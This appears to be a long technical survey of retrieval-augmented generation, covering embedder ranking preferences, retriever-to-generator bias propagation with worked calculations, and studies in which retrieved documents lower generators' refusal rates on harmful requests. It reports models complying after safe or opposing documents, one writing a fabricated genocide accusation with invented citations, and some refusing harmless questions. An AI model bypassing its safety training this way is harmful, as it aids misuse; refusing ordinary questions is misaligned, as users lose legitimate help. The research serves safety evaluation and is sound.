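Suppose 60% of marked passages are polished and only 40% of equally relevant negatives are. A polished passage then gains ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and an unpolished one loses 0.41. If training multiplied similarities by 20, as in the earlier calculation, the similarity itself shifts by 0.02 in either direction. In the table of four chunks, the content alone might have put the engineer's guide at 0.81 and the machine-written summary at 0.78. The extra term moves them to 0.79 and 0.80, and the guide drops out of the top three.

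Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, tested the mechanism directly by adding the string "[X]" to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others, then training two small embedders on that set. In the test set, the string appeared on half of the relevant documents, so it carried no information. The embedders still ranked relevant documents without the string lower than those with it, while BM25, which doesn't learn from labels, did not.

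Style is harder to control in real data, but Huang and colleagues tried two interventions. In the first, they took every negative from passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so that positives and negatives no longer differed in polish. The average preference for machine-written text was −0.023, compared with −0.097 when they mixed in hard negatives and −0.109 with hard negatives alone. Search was somewhat weaker, with an average NDCG@5 of 0.475 compared with 0.493 for the mixture.

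The second intervention needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the vectors of machine-written and human-written versions of about 1,100 passages, scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction n, and removed that direction from each passage's vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

The correction left between 13% and 68% of the original preference, depending on the embedder. It is useful when the embedder belongs to another company, because an integrator that stores the vectors can apply it without access to the model's weights.

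Both interventions support the shortcut account, but neither fully isolates style. Changing the negatives also changes how hard the training task is. Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor to the preference rather than its only cause.

### Length, position, wording and type of document

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) compared pairs of documents that both contained the answer to a question but differed in one feature. Embedders gave a document a higher score when the answer came at the beginning, when little other text surrounded the answer, when the document repeated the name in the question, and when it spelled that name the same way. For a question about when Seyhun was born, they scored a text that used the name "Seyhun" above the same text with "Houshang Seyhoun".

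Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these features together would outweigh the right answer. One question was who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. The first document repeated the title and mentioned the game's mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrieval models chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Most of the eight are now old, and few real documents are this unhelpful. Still, the newer ReasonIR-8B reached only 8.0%, and an attacker who wants a page to rank highly can write it to fit these preferences.

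Valentini and colleagues looked for preferences in more recent embedders from NVIDIA, Alibaba and BAAI, a research institute in Beijing. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's vector alone, without any query, whether annotators would have marked the document as relevant to at least one query. The classifier did better than chance on most datasets. The embedders ranked documents with low classifier scores lower, even for queries to which those documents were relevant.

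The favoured documents tend to be self-contained explanations of mainstream topics. On Wikipedia, they are comprehensive paragraphs rather than fragments with isolated facts. Among answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the embedders favoured theoretical explanations over step-by-step instructions for a specific task. This is a problem for a support assistant, because its customers mostly want instructions.

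The preference for comprehensive passages seems to conflict with the preference for short text that Fayyaz and colleagues found, since comprehensive passages tend to be longer. The results probably differ because they lengthened their documents with sentences that had little to do with the question, whereas a good encyclopedia paragraph stays on its subject. If so, an integrator can weaken the preference for short text by splitting its pages where the subject changes.

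The classifiers' scores for the three developers' embedders correlated at between 0.49 and 0.69, which Valentini and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Replacing one developer's embedder with another's may therefore leave this preference largely in place, unlike the preference for machine-written text. An ordinary benchmark might not reveal it, because Valentini and colleagues found no drop in overall search quality, only that some relevant documents were harder to find than others. Their evidence on real collections is a correlation. It remained when they matched documents on length and other features, but it doesn't prove that training labels cause the gap.

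They used only English datasets. They suggest that a document's language could work as a shortcut in the same way, but they did not test this. Such a shortcut would matter to an integrator whose manuals exist in both English and Korean. None of these experiments tests whether models favour documents with a particular political viewpoint either. The closest evidence is on social bias, from Kim and colleagues' work on embedders that favour pages about men.

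### Do rerankers correct the embedder?

The older evidence suggests that rerankers don't undo an embedder's preferences, though in principle they could, since they read each document in full alongside the query. Dai and colleagues used BM25 to fetch 100 passages from the mixed SciFact collection and passed them to two rerankers, MiniLM and monoT5. BM25 had put human text first more often, with a relative difference of +23.9%. After reranking, the difference was −42.2% with MiniLM and −67.3% with monoT5, meaning that both put LLM-written text first more often. On ChatGPT's rewrites, the difference went from 0.0% with BM25 to −64.4% with MiniLM and −59.4% with monoT5.

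Those rerankers introduced a preference that the first search didn't have. Dai and colleagues put only BM25 in front of them, so their results don't show whether a reranker adds to an embedder's preference. Both rerankers are also several years old, and the two 2026 studies of machine-written text tested only embedders, so the size of the effect in a current product such as Cohere's Rerank 5 remains open. An integrator could measure the effect by repeating the experiment on its own corpus.

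The setting of k matters here too. When Dai and colleagues scored the top five places instead of only the first, monoT5's figure shrank from −67.3% to −11.0%, because five places often have room for both versions of a passage. An integrator that passes only one or two chunks to the generator gets nearly the full effect. A reranker, however good, can't promote a document that the embedder left out of the shortlist.

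### Harmful requests

Ranking by relevance is also the wrong goal when the request is harmful, because the most relevant passage can be a dangerous one. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested six embedders, some of which follow written instructions about what to look for. They used 520 harmful requests and a corpus that mixed dangerous passages into Wikipedia. The oldest model, DPR, ranked the matching dangerous passage first for 16% of the requests, and the other five did so for 49% to 61%. The four built on large language models ranked it in the top five for more than 78% of the requests. In general, the embedders that did better on ordinary questions were also better at finding the dangerous passages.

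These rates may be somewhat high. A language model wrote the dangerous passages, while the harmless ones came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for machine-written text could have raised the dangerous passages in the ranking.

Two of the embedders, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, were built from safety-trained language models. They still ranked the matching passage first for 61% and 49% of the requests, respectively. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse, but an embedder can't refuse because it gives every document a similarity score and one document always ranks first. Any refusal has to come from elsewhere in the pipeline, such as a filter on the corpus or on incoming queries.

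A vendor could also safety-train the embedder or reranker itself. BehnamGhader and colleagues leave that to future work, and it isn't obvious what the training should aim for. An embedder that placed every passage about poisons far from every query would hide those passages from a poison-control centre as well as from a poisoner. Since voyage-4 and Rerank 5 weren't among the six models tested, an integrator can't infer their behaviour from these results. The integrator would have to ask each vendor whether its model had any safety training and how often it ranks dangerous passages highly, because NDCG@10 doesn't measure either.

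### What the generator never receives

How much a skewed selection changes the answer depends on the generator, but no generator can use a document that isn't in its prompt. A careful generator can compare dates and choose this year's guide over the summary of last year's, but only if it receives both. If it receives only the summary, it may not report that its documents don't answer the question, because the summary seems to answer it. Some assistants let the generator search again, but the second search uses the same embedder, so a guide that ranked low because of its style may rank low again.

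A better generator would not fix this, and neither a faithfulness score nor a test that supplies the generator with the right documents would detect it.

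## How much of the retriever's bias reaches the answer?

A generator may follow the documents it receives closely or answer much as it would have without them. Kim and colleagues measured this for gender and political bias by changing an embedder's bias in steps and scoring the answers. The bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the retrieved documents, so an integrator can often correct a whole system's bias by adjusting its embedder. But the relationship differed between generators, and testing the components separately did not reveal what it would be.

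### A score from −1 to 1

Kim and colleagues needed questions whose answers could be skewed without being wrong. For gender, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions whose answer could be either a man or a woman, such as who is famous for breaking athletic records, and the generator replied with one name. For politics, the generator picked one of two opposing statements, for example that a higher minimum wage helps low-paid workers or that it destroys jobs. They tested on 145 gender questions and 200 political ones, and kept another 172 and 600, respectively, for training.

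A document or an answer scores +1 if it relates only to women, −1 if it relates only to men, and 0 if it relates to both or neither. In politics, conservative views score +1 and liberal views −1. The bias b of a set is the average score. If a system names a woman in 20 answers out of 100 and a man in the other 80, then

b = (20 − 80) / 100 = −0.6

Kim and colleagues applied the same score at four places in the pipeline:

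| Symbol | What it averages over |
|---|---|
| C_b, corpus bias | every document in the corpus |
| E_b, embedder bias | the top-ranked document for each query |
| L_b, generator bias | the generator's answers without any document |
| R_b, system bias | the generator's answers with the top-ranked document |

E_b depends on the corpus as well as the embedder, because an embedder can't retrieve pages about women from a corpus that has none.

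GPT-4o-mini labelled the documents and the gender answers. On a small sample of political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 64% of the time. The political scores for documents are therefore rather noisy, mostly because people disagree about what counts as liberal.

The embedder, GTE-base (109 million parameters), supplied one document per question. The six generators, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Mistral 7B. Follow-up studies from 2026 tried other ways of correcting the bias, but they used generators of about the same age, so they don't show how closely the newest commercial models follow their documents.

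### Amplify or cancel?

On gender, every component was biased towards men. The generators scored between −0.51 and −0.67 on their own, and the embedder scored −0.25. Adding the embedder made Llama 8B more biased, from −0.52 to −0.62, and Llama 70B slightly less biased, from −0.61 to −0.56.

On politics, the embedder scored −0.43. Llama 8B's score went from −0.85 alone to −0.50 in the system, while Gemma 9B's went from −0.14 to −0.25. Kim and colleagues concluded that even with exact scores for the embedder and the generator, it is hard to predict whether combining them will amplify or reduce the bias.

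They then fine-tuned 120 copies of the embedder, 60 for each subject, with the contrastive training that vendors use to teach relevance. Documents about women or with conservative views served as the positives, and documents about men or with liberal views as the negatives. The copies differed in how long they trained and how much of the model changed. Kim and colleagues chose 20 copies per subject, spread evenly from one extreme of bias to the other, and connected each to all six generators, which made 240 systems. For every generator, the results followed the same kind of equation:

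R_b = s × E_b + L_b + ε

The sensitivity s is how much the bias of the answers changes when the bias of the retrieved documents changes by one unit. At s = 1 the answers' bias changes as much as the documents' bias does, and at s = 0 the documents' bias has no effect. L_b is the generator's own bias, taken from the table. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as documents that are irrelevant or badly written.

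Individual answers show this sensitivity. When asked who led a movement for civil rights, Llama 405B named Martin Luther King Jr. when the original embedder fetched a page about him. When Kim and colleagues switched to a fine-tuned embedder that fetched a page about Rosa Parks, the model named her instead. For a question about renewable energy, a fine-tuned embedder fetched a Republican text in favour of free markets. Given this text, Llama 8B chose the free-market statement, but Gemma 9B still chose government investment.

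Fine-tuning the embedder could bring the bias of most of the systems to zero. When the embedder had a bias of 0.32 towards women, the answers of the 405-billion-parameter Llama were balanced between men and women, so an embedder with 109 million parameters offset the bias of a generator several thousand times its size. The task made this more likely, because the generator received one page and had to give one name, and the political prompt instructed it to choose the best answer based on the context. Kim and colleagues expect that a different prompt could change how sensitive the system is to the embedder's bias.

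### Same scores, different lines

For each generator, Kim and colleagues report the system's bias with the original embedder and the embedder bias at which the system reaches zero. Two points are enough to draw a line. For Llama 405B on politics, the system scores −0.47 at an embedder bias of −0.43 and reaches zero at 0.04:

slope = 0.47 / (0.04 + 0.43) = 1.00

bias with a neutral embedder = −1.00 × 0.04 = −0.04

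For Mistral, the system scores −0.52 at −0.43 and reaches zero at 0.53:

slope = 0.52 / (0.53 + 0.43) = 0.54

bias with a neutral embedder = −0.54 × 0.53 = −0.29

The same calculation for all six generators on politics gives the last two columns below.

| Generator | Alone | With the original embedder | Embedder bias that brings the system to zero | Slope | With a neutral embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
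| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |

These slopes are approximate, because the original embedder was not among the 20 fine-tuned copies and may lie slightly off the line. The slope for Gemma 27B is based on a difference of only 0.02. But the order of the slopes matches Kim and colleagues' description of their plots, in which Llama 405B is more sensitive than Llama 8B or Mistral, and the two Gemma models are the least sensitive.

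To correct the bias, Llama 405B needs an almost neutral embedder, while Mistral needs one that leans heavily towards conservative documents. An integrator could not predict this difference from the two models' scores, which are the same alone (−0.81) and nearly the same with the original embedder.

The equation doesn't help predict this, because ε is large. If ε were small, a system combining Llama 405B with a neutral embedder would have a bias close to Llama's own, −0.81. The system's bias is −0.04 instead, so ε is 0.77, nearly as large as the bias it is supposed to correct. For Mistral, ε is 0.52. The evidence supports a linear relationship, but not the claim that the generator's own bias sets the line's intercept.

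A weighted average fits the political results better, although Kim and colleagues don't propose one:

R_b = s × E_b + (1 − s) × L_b

Under this formula, a generator that is influenced more by its documents is influenced less by its own leaning. With a neutral embedder, the formula's predictions come within about 0.1 of the line for all six generators. It fails on gender, where it predicts scores near zero and the lines give −0.30 to −0.40. One likely reason is that a page mentioning both men and women counts as neutral, but the generator still has to choose one name from it. The formula also requires s, which an integrator can measure only by running the generator with different documents.

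### Why the corrective embedder leans the other way

With a neutral embedder, a system still has whatever bias the generator adds. To reach zero, the documents have to push in the opposite direction, and how hard depends on the sensitivity:

corrective embedder bias = −(bias with a neutral embedder) / s

For Mistral on politics, the corrective bias was 0.29 / 0.54, or about 0.53. On gender, all six generators needed an embedder biased towards women, with values between 0.32 and 0.38. The corrective bias was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations of generator and topic, although the value of 0.04 for Llama 405B on politics is close to neutral. The exception was Gemma 27B on politics, which had almost no leaning of its own and a slope so small that the embedder made little difference.

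An embedder's bias can't exceed 1, so it can't correct the generator's remaining bias when that bias is larger than the generator's sensitivity, s. Kim and colleagues found one such case, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2, which had a strong political bias and low sensitivity.

A vendor that tested its embedder alone would prefer a neutral embedder to one with a bias of 0.32. But when Llama 405B writes the answers, only the biased embedder of the two leads to balanced answers about people.

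The correction can lower search quality. Kim and colleagues measured NDCG@1 (NDCG for the first-ranked document only) on several public search benchmarks. The original embedder scored 0.526. The embedders that corrected gender bias scored 0.519 to 0.528, but the one that corrected Llama 8B's political bias scored 0.481. A method that needs no training did worse, scoring 0.369 to 0.506. It amplified the part of each query's vector that points towards the word "female" or "republican". Picking at random among the top eight documents barely changed the bias, because most of the eight were biased in the same direction.

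### What happens when the generator changes

One objection to a deliberately skewed embedder is that it does harm as soon as someone replaces the generator it was meant to offset. The political lines show that the danger is real. Suppose an integrator tunes its embedder to 0.53 for Mistral and later switches to Llama 405B. The system's bias would then be about

1.00 × 0.53 − 0.04 = +0.49

which is as far towards conservative views as the uncorrected system was towards liberal ones. A neutral embedder would have been safer for an integrator that expects to switch. Across the six generators, its worst result is −0.29, with Mistral.

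The objection is much weaker for gender. An embedder tuned to 0.38 for Mistral would leave Llama 405B at about +0.07, because the six generators need similar corrections. Generators outside this group may need different ones. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) kept the retriever and the corpus fixed and replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 70-billion version from the same release. The system went from favouring men to favouring women on four of nine topics. A correction tuned to the smaller model would have increased the larger model's bias towards women on those topics.

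Kim and colleagues reply that a deployed system usually keeps its components, so an integrator can choose the embedder case by case. This is reasonable for an integrator that runs its own copy of the generator, but less so for one that rents a generator, since the vendor decides when to retire the model. The arithmetic would be the same if one company made every component, but separate ownership limits who can apply the correction. An embedder's vendor sells to customers with many different generators and can't ship one embedder that corrects them all.

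### What the experiment leaves out

Kim and colleagues offer no way to find the corrective embedder before deployment without building a trial system. The trial needs queries similar to the real ones and a generator with the same sensitivity as the deployed one. The corpus matters less. With Llama 405B, the corrective embedder still worked after small changes to the mix of documents in small balanced collections. The straight lines also appeared with other corpora and with a different embedder, E5, although E5 changed the slopes. When they trained an embedder far beyond the corrective point, the relation between the corpus's bias and the system's bias was no longer linear.

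They also treated gender and politics separately, each with two groups. They leave to future work whether an embedder that corrects one bias might disturb the other. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) study a wider range of biases, covering gender, race, age and religion in English, Japanese and Chinese. Park and colleagues report that Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala found that the answers amplified the bias of the retrieved documents.

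### Controlling the documents directly

Most pipelines give the generator several documents, and many integrators can't fine-tune their embedder. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues controlled bias without changing the embedder. They split a political corpus into liberal and conservative halves, fetched the best document from each, and had a simple reranker choose one at random with a set probability. If the reranker picks the conservative document with probability m, the expected bias of the retrieved documents is 2m − 1, so m = 0.6 gives a bias of 0.2 with no training. The linear relation held for all four generators they tried.

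Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended this to two, three and five documents and added gender. Each position p in the prompt gets its own sensitivity, or weight, w_p:

R_b = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + w_k × E_k + L_b + ε

E₁ is the bias of the documents in first place across all questions, E₂ is the bias of those in second place, and so on. Suppose the weights for first and second place are 0.5 and 0.2, and the system's bias with balanced documents is −0.1. Setting E₁ to 0.2 and E₂ to 0 brings the system's bias to zero, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which cancels the −0.1.

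To estimate the weights, they ran each generator with many combinations of biases at the different positions. For five documents that meant 243 combinations, each on 200 political questions or 220 gender questions. They checked how well the equation predicted combinations it had not been fitted to. On politics it accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation. On gender it accounted for about 99% with two documents, but with five documents the figure for Gemma fell to 40%, possibly because Gemma refused so many questions. Each position mattered less as the number of documents grew. Llama relied most on the first documents in both subjects, while Qwen relied more on later ones for gender. With five documents, a few weights were negative, so a document about a woman in one of those positions made the system slightly more likely to choose a man.

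This study adds another reason to distrust the score of a generator tested alone. Llama 8B alone scored −0.52 on Kim and colleagues' gender questions, where it had to come up with a name, but −0.07 on Zhao and colleagues' questions, where it chose between a man and a woman. It scored −0.80 once it received one document from a retriever with a bias of −0.80. Mistral alone scored 0 only because it refused every question, and refusals count as 0.

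Zhao and colleagues used the fitted equation to choose documents. Their method, FARO, looks for the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1. They then ran the selections through the real generators:

| Subject and generator | Documents | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Llama 8B | 5 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 0.999 |
| Politics, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | −0.47 | +0.05 | 0.809 |
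| Politics, Gemma 9B | 2 | −0.15 | −0.16 | 1.000 |
| Gender, Llama 8B | 2 | −0.80 | +0.02 | 0.885 |
| Gender, Gemma 9B | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.972 |

A relevance of 1 means that the generator still gets the most relevant documents among 20 candidates, and 0 means that it gets the least relevant. The measured bias ended within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 24 combinations of subject, generator and number of documents. Gemma was the generator in four of the other seven. On politics, FARO left the documents given to Gemma almost unchanged because the equation wrongly predicted that the system was already within the limit.

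FARO doesn't need access to any model's weights, so an integrator could use it with rented components. It does need every document to be labelled with the group it favours. The integrator makes the correction through the retriever, but needs thousands of trial answers from the generator to work out what that correction should be. For five documents on politics, testing 243 combinations on 200 questions takes 48,600 answers.

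### When the average hides opposite biases

All of these methods aim for an average of zero across a set of questions, which a system could reach by favouring men on half the subjects and women on the other half. Park and colleagues found this pattern in a pipeline with an embedder, a reranker and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each question named a man and a woman who were both correct answers, so the right reply was "Both". They subtracted the share of replies naming only the woman from the share naming only the man. The difference was +0.021 on questions about actors and filmmakers and −0.036 on human rights. Across five topics, the differences nearly cancelled out, averaging −0.0004, although the average absolute difference was 0.0175. These gaps are far smaller than Kim and colleagues' scores, partly because the generator could name both people.

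Park and colleagues then compared several corrections, including Kim and colleagues' method of fine-tuning the retriever. The table shows the average size of the gap over nine topics.

| Correction | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0169 |
| One fine-tuned retriever for all topics | 0.0162 |
| One fine-tuned retriever per topic | 0.0118 |
| One adapted reranker for all topics | 0.0175 |
| One adapted reranker per topic | 0.0083 |

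The single retriever achieved little because it pushed seven of the nine topics towards men, including actors and filmmakers, where the gap grew from 0.021 to 0.032. Adapting the reranker separately for each topic cut the average gap by 51%, and by 40% on a second dataset not used in training. Accuracy stayed about the same on both.

To train the reranker, Park and colleagues gave the generator each retrieved document on its own, sampled five replies, and recorded which person it named. They then taught the reranker to prefer documents that led the generator towards the disadvantaged group. This works better than counting documents about men and women because the retriever's skew often didn't match the skew in the answers. On eight of the nine topics, the retriever was more likely to place the woman's article in the top five, yet the system favoured the man on four topics.

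Park and colleagues argue that correcting one component can be enough, and they prefer the reranker because it only reorders documents that the embedder has already found. However, their method reduced the gap by only about a third with each of two other generators, even after they adapted the reranker to each one. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the largest gap, which was on computer science, shrank only from −0.051 to −0.049, because every stronger correction they tried lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

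*Fair RAG*, by Haque, Fu and colleagues, corrects for bias in both retrieval and generation. A reranker balances the retrieved documents, and a later step estimates the remaining bias and adjusts the generator's logits, the raw scores used to choose each word. An integrator can make this second correction only if the generator's vendor gives it access to the logits.

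## Does a generator's safety training hold when another company's retriever supplies documents?

Retrieved documents also lead many generators to answer harmful questions that they would otherwise refuse. Vendors train their models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly with prompts that contain no documents. The effect varies greatly between generators, and most of the careful experiments used small or old ones.

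### Eleven generators with and without documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven generators from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others on 5,592 harmful questions. They asked each question first without documents, and then with the five paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest out of 20 million from Wikipedia and instructions to use only those documents. Meta's Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, classified the responses.

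The share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2% when it answered from Wikipedia documents, even though Wikipedia is a fairly tame corpus. The model's unsafe answers also spread from seven categories of harm to all 16. Eight of the eleven generators changed markedly. Letting the generators use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe responses stayed very low with documents. It also had the best score on harmless questions whose answers were in the documents (77.8%), so it could use them and still respond safely. Gemma 7B looked safe with documents only because it used them poorly. It answered just 42.5% of the harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2% of them. The remaining exception, Zephyr, was already very unsafe without documents.

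An and colleagues then checked whether the documents themselves contained harmful answers. They counted a set of five as harmful if two judges agreed that at least one document in it answered the harmful question. Only 5.3% of the sets did. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers breaks down as follows:

P(unsafe answer) = P(safe set) × P(unsafe answer, given a safe set) + P(harmful set) × P(unsafe answer, given a harmful set)

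= 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%

= 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

A harmful set of documents made an unsafe answer four times as likely, but harmful sets were rare, so 81.8% of the unsafe answers followed safe documents. The table gives the rates for seven of the generators, and its last column comes from the same calculation.

| Generator | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents | All questions, with documents |
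|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |

Some of the "safe" sets may have been mislabelled. An and colleagues corrected false alarms by hand, but a harmful document stayed in the safe group if either judge missed it. Such misses could explain the whole rise in Llama 3 8B's rate only if about a quarter of the safe sets contained a harmful answer, which seems far too many for paragraphs from Wikipedia.

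A new retriever could also make the system less safe while the generator stays the same. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that embedders that are better at ordinary searches are generally better at finding dangerous passages too. Suppose an integrator replaces BM25 with a retriever that finds a harmful answer for 20% of these questions instead of 5.3%. If Llama 3 8B responds to safe and harmful sets as before, its overall rate rises to 12.6% (0.8 × 7.9% + 0.2 × 31.5%).

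### Four kinds of prompt

An and colleagues used whatever BM25 found, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of a harmful answer in the documents from the effect of the topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves. They wrote their questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, and tested five small open models on 346 questions spread over 20 kinds of harm. Each generator got every question under four conditions:

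- no documents
- one document that contained the answer
- two or three documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer
- up to three random harmless documents, for example about arboretums

They graded the answers separately for accuracy and harm. An answer was accurate if it gave the specific harmful information in a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers.

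| Generator | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three judges decided by majority vote whether responses were harmful. Every generator was most harmful when a document contained the answer and least harmful with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful, though its rate was still very low, and Qwen was clearly more harmful.

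Across all generators and conditions, about 24% of answers were accurate but only 17% counted as harmful. Some of the difference comes from answers the judges probably should have flagged. In other answers, the generator said the information was for educational purposes only and then gave it in detail.

The low harm with random documents is also partly misleading. Generators often declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous, so this protection depends on the corpus. If someone asks a software company's support assistant about poisons, its manuals will be as irrelevant as the articles on arboretums. A chemical supplier could build an assistant from the same three models and get much less protection, because its documents would be on topic.

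### When safe documents are enough

The two studies partly disagree about whether safe documents can make a generator more harmful. An and colleagues found that nine of the eleven generators they tested gave more unsafe answers with safe documents than with no documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that only Qwen clearly became more harmful when given on-topic documents that lacked the answer.

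The difference may come from the questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts and checked that the on-topic documents didn't supply even part of the answer. An and colleagues also included open-ended writing tasks. In one, a generator used a document about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. A generator can do a task like that with harmless facts, but they don't help much with a question that has one specific answer. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both sets of questions on the same generators.

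In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired harmful requests with real web pages that argue against them, such as safety warnings and fact-checks. They scored answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, the average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with an opposing page on the same topic, and 1.70 with opposing pages on other topics. One model refused to edit a Wikipedia article to accuse Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas when it had no page. When given a fact-check debunking that accusation, it wrote the edit and included citations that weren't in the fact-check.

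The increase was statistically reliable for five of the eight models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also tested three of the eight, and the results match. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B showed no reliable change. Safe documents are therefore enough to make some generators harmful if the documents are about the same topic as the request.

### Where the harmful content comes from

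An and colleagues offer three explanations for why a generator gives harmful answers when the retrieved documents are safe. One is that the generator uses harmless facts for a harmful purpose, as with the speech about climate change. They found this by reading a sample of answers, which shows that it happens but not how often.

Another possible explanation is that the generator adds harmful information from its own knowledge, even when the prompt tells it to use only the documents. The evidence for this is indirect. When the generators received harmless questions with random documents, they still answered between 0.3% and 28.8% of the questions correctly, so they must have used their own knowledge.

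They also suspect that safety training fails to carry over because summarising sources is unlike the tasks in that training. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) make a similar guess in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, that documents lead a model to treat a request as a summarising job instead of judging whether it is safe.

Nawal and colleagues tested the role of the model's own knowledge more directly, on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5. They looked at answers that an opposing page had made more harmful. Most were worded more like what the same model writes with its refusals disabled than like the page. The comparison covers only 14 answers from the smaller model and 11 from the larger.

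They also measured the probability that a reply would start like a refusal, using 50 requests per model for which they had already seen the effect. For the 7B model the probabilities were:

| What the model received | Probability of a refusal |
|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 |
| Same page with neutral placeholders for the words about the harmful topic | 0.65 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 |

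For these requests, the words about the harmful topic caused most of the drop in safety. This counts against Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the mere presence of retrieved text makes a model less safe. They varied the number of documents the model received and the accuracy of the search, but did not test irrelevant documents. It is unknown whether the 7B and 14B results hold for models from other vendors.

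### Is the safest generator alone also the safest with documents?

An and colleagues conclude that the safest generator without documents will probably also be the safest with them, and their rankings do stay broadly similar. But generators that are equally safe without documents can differ widely with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B all gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents. With documents, Claude's rate was about 1% and the other two were near 9%. An integrator who compared only their rates without documents would have had no reason to prefer Claude.

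*RAG-Safety-Bench* has a clearer counterexample. Phi was the safest of the five models and Llama the second-safest, both with and without documents. But Qwen was the third-safest without documents and the most harmful with on-topic documents or a document that held the answer. An integrator that picked Qwen over Gemma because Qwen was safer without documents would have built the more harmful pipeline.

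### How much the judges disagree

Each of these harm rates depends on the choice of judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. They measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

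Suppose two judges each flag 15% of answers as harmful. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of answers. If they actually agree on 87%, kappa is (0.87 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.49, so judges can agree on most answers and still disagree on many of those that at least one of them flags as harmful.

Agreement between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, corrected for chance, was 0.66 (Cohen's kappa). ShieldGemma's kappas with those two were only 0.47 and 0.48. An and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 agreed with another judge 85% of the time, but they don't correct for chance. If each judge had flagged 15% of answers, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.41.

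How the judges disagree depends on the topic. On questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of answers and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud doesn't fit neatly under any of these. On chemical weapons, however, it flagged 33.0% of answers, about twice as many as LlamaGuard. An integrator who tests for fraud with ShieldGemma could get a nearly perfect but misleading safety score.

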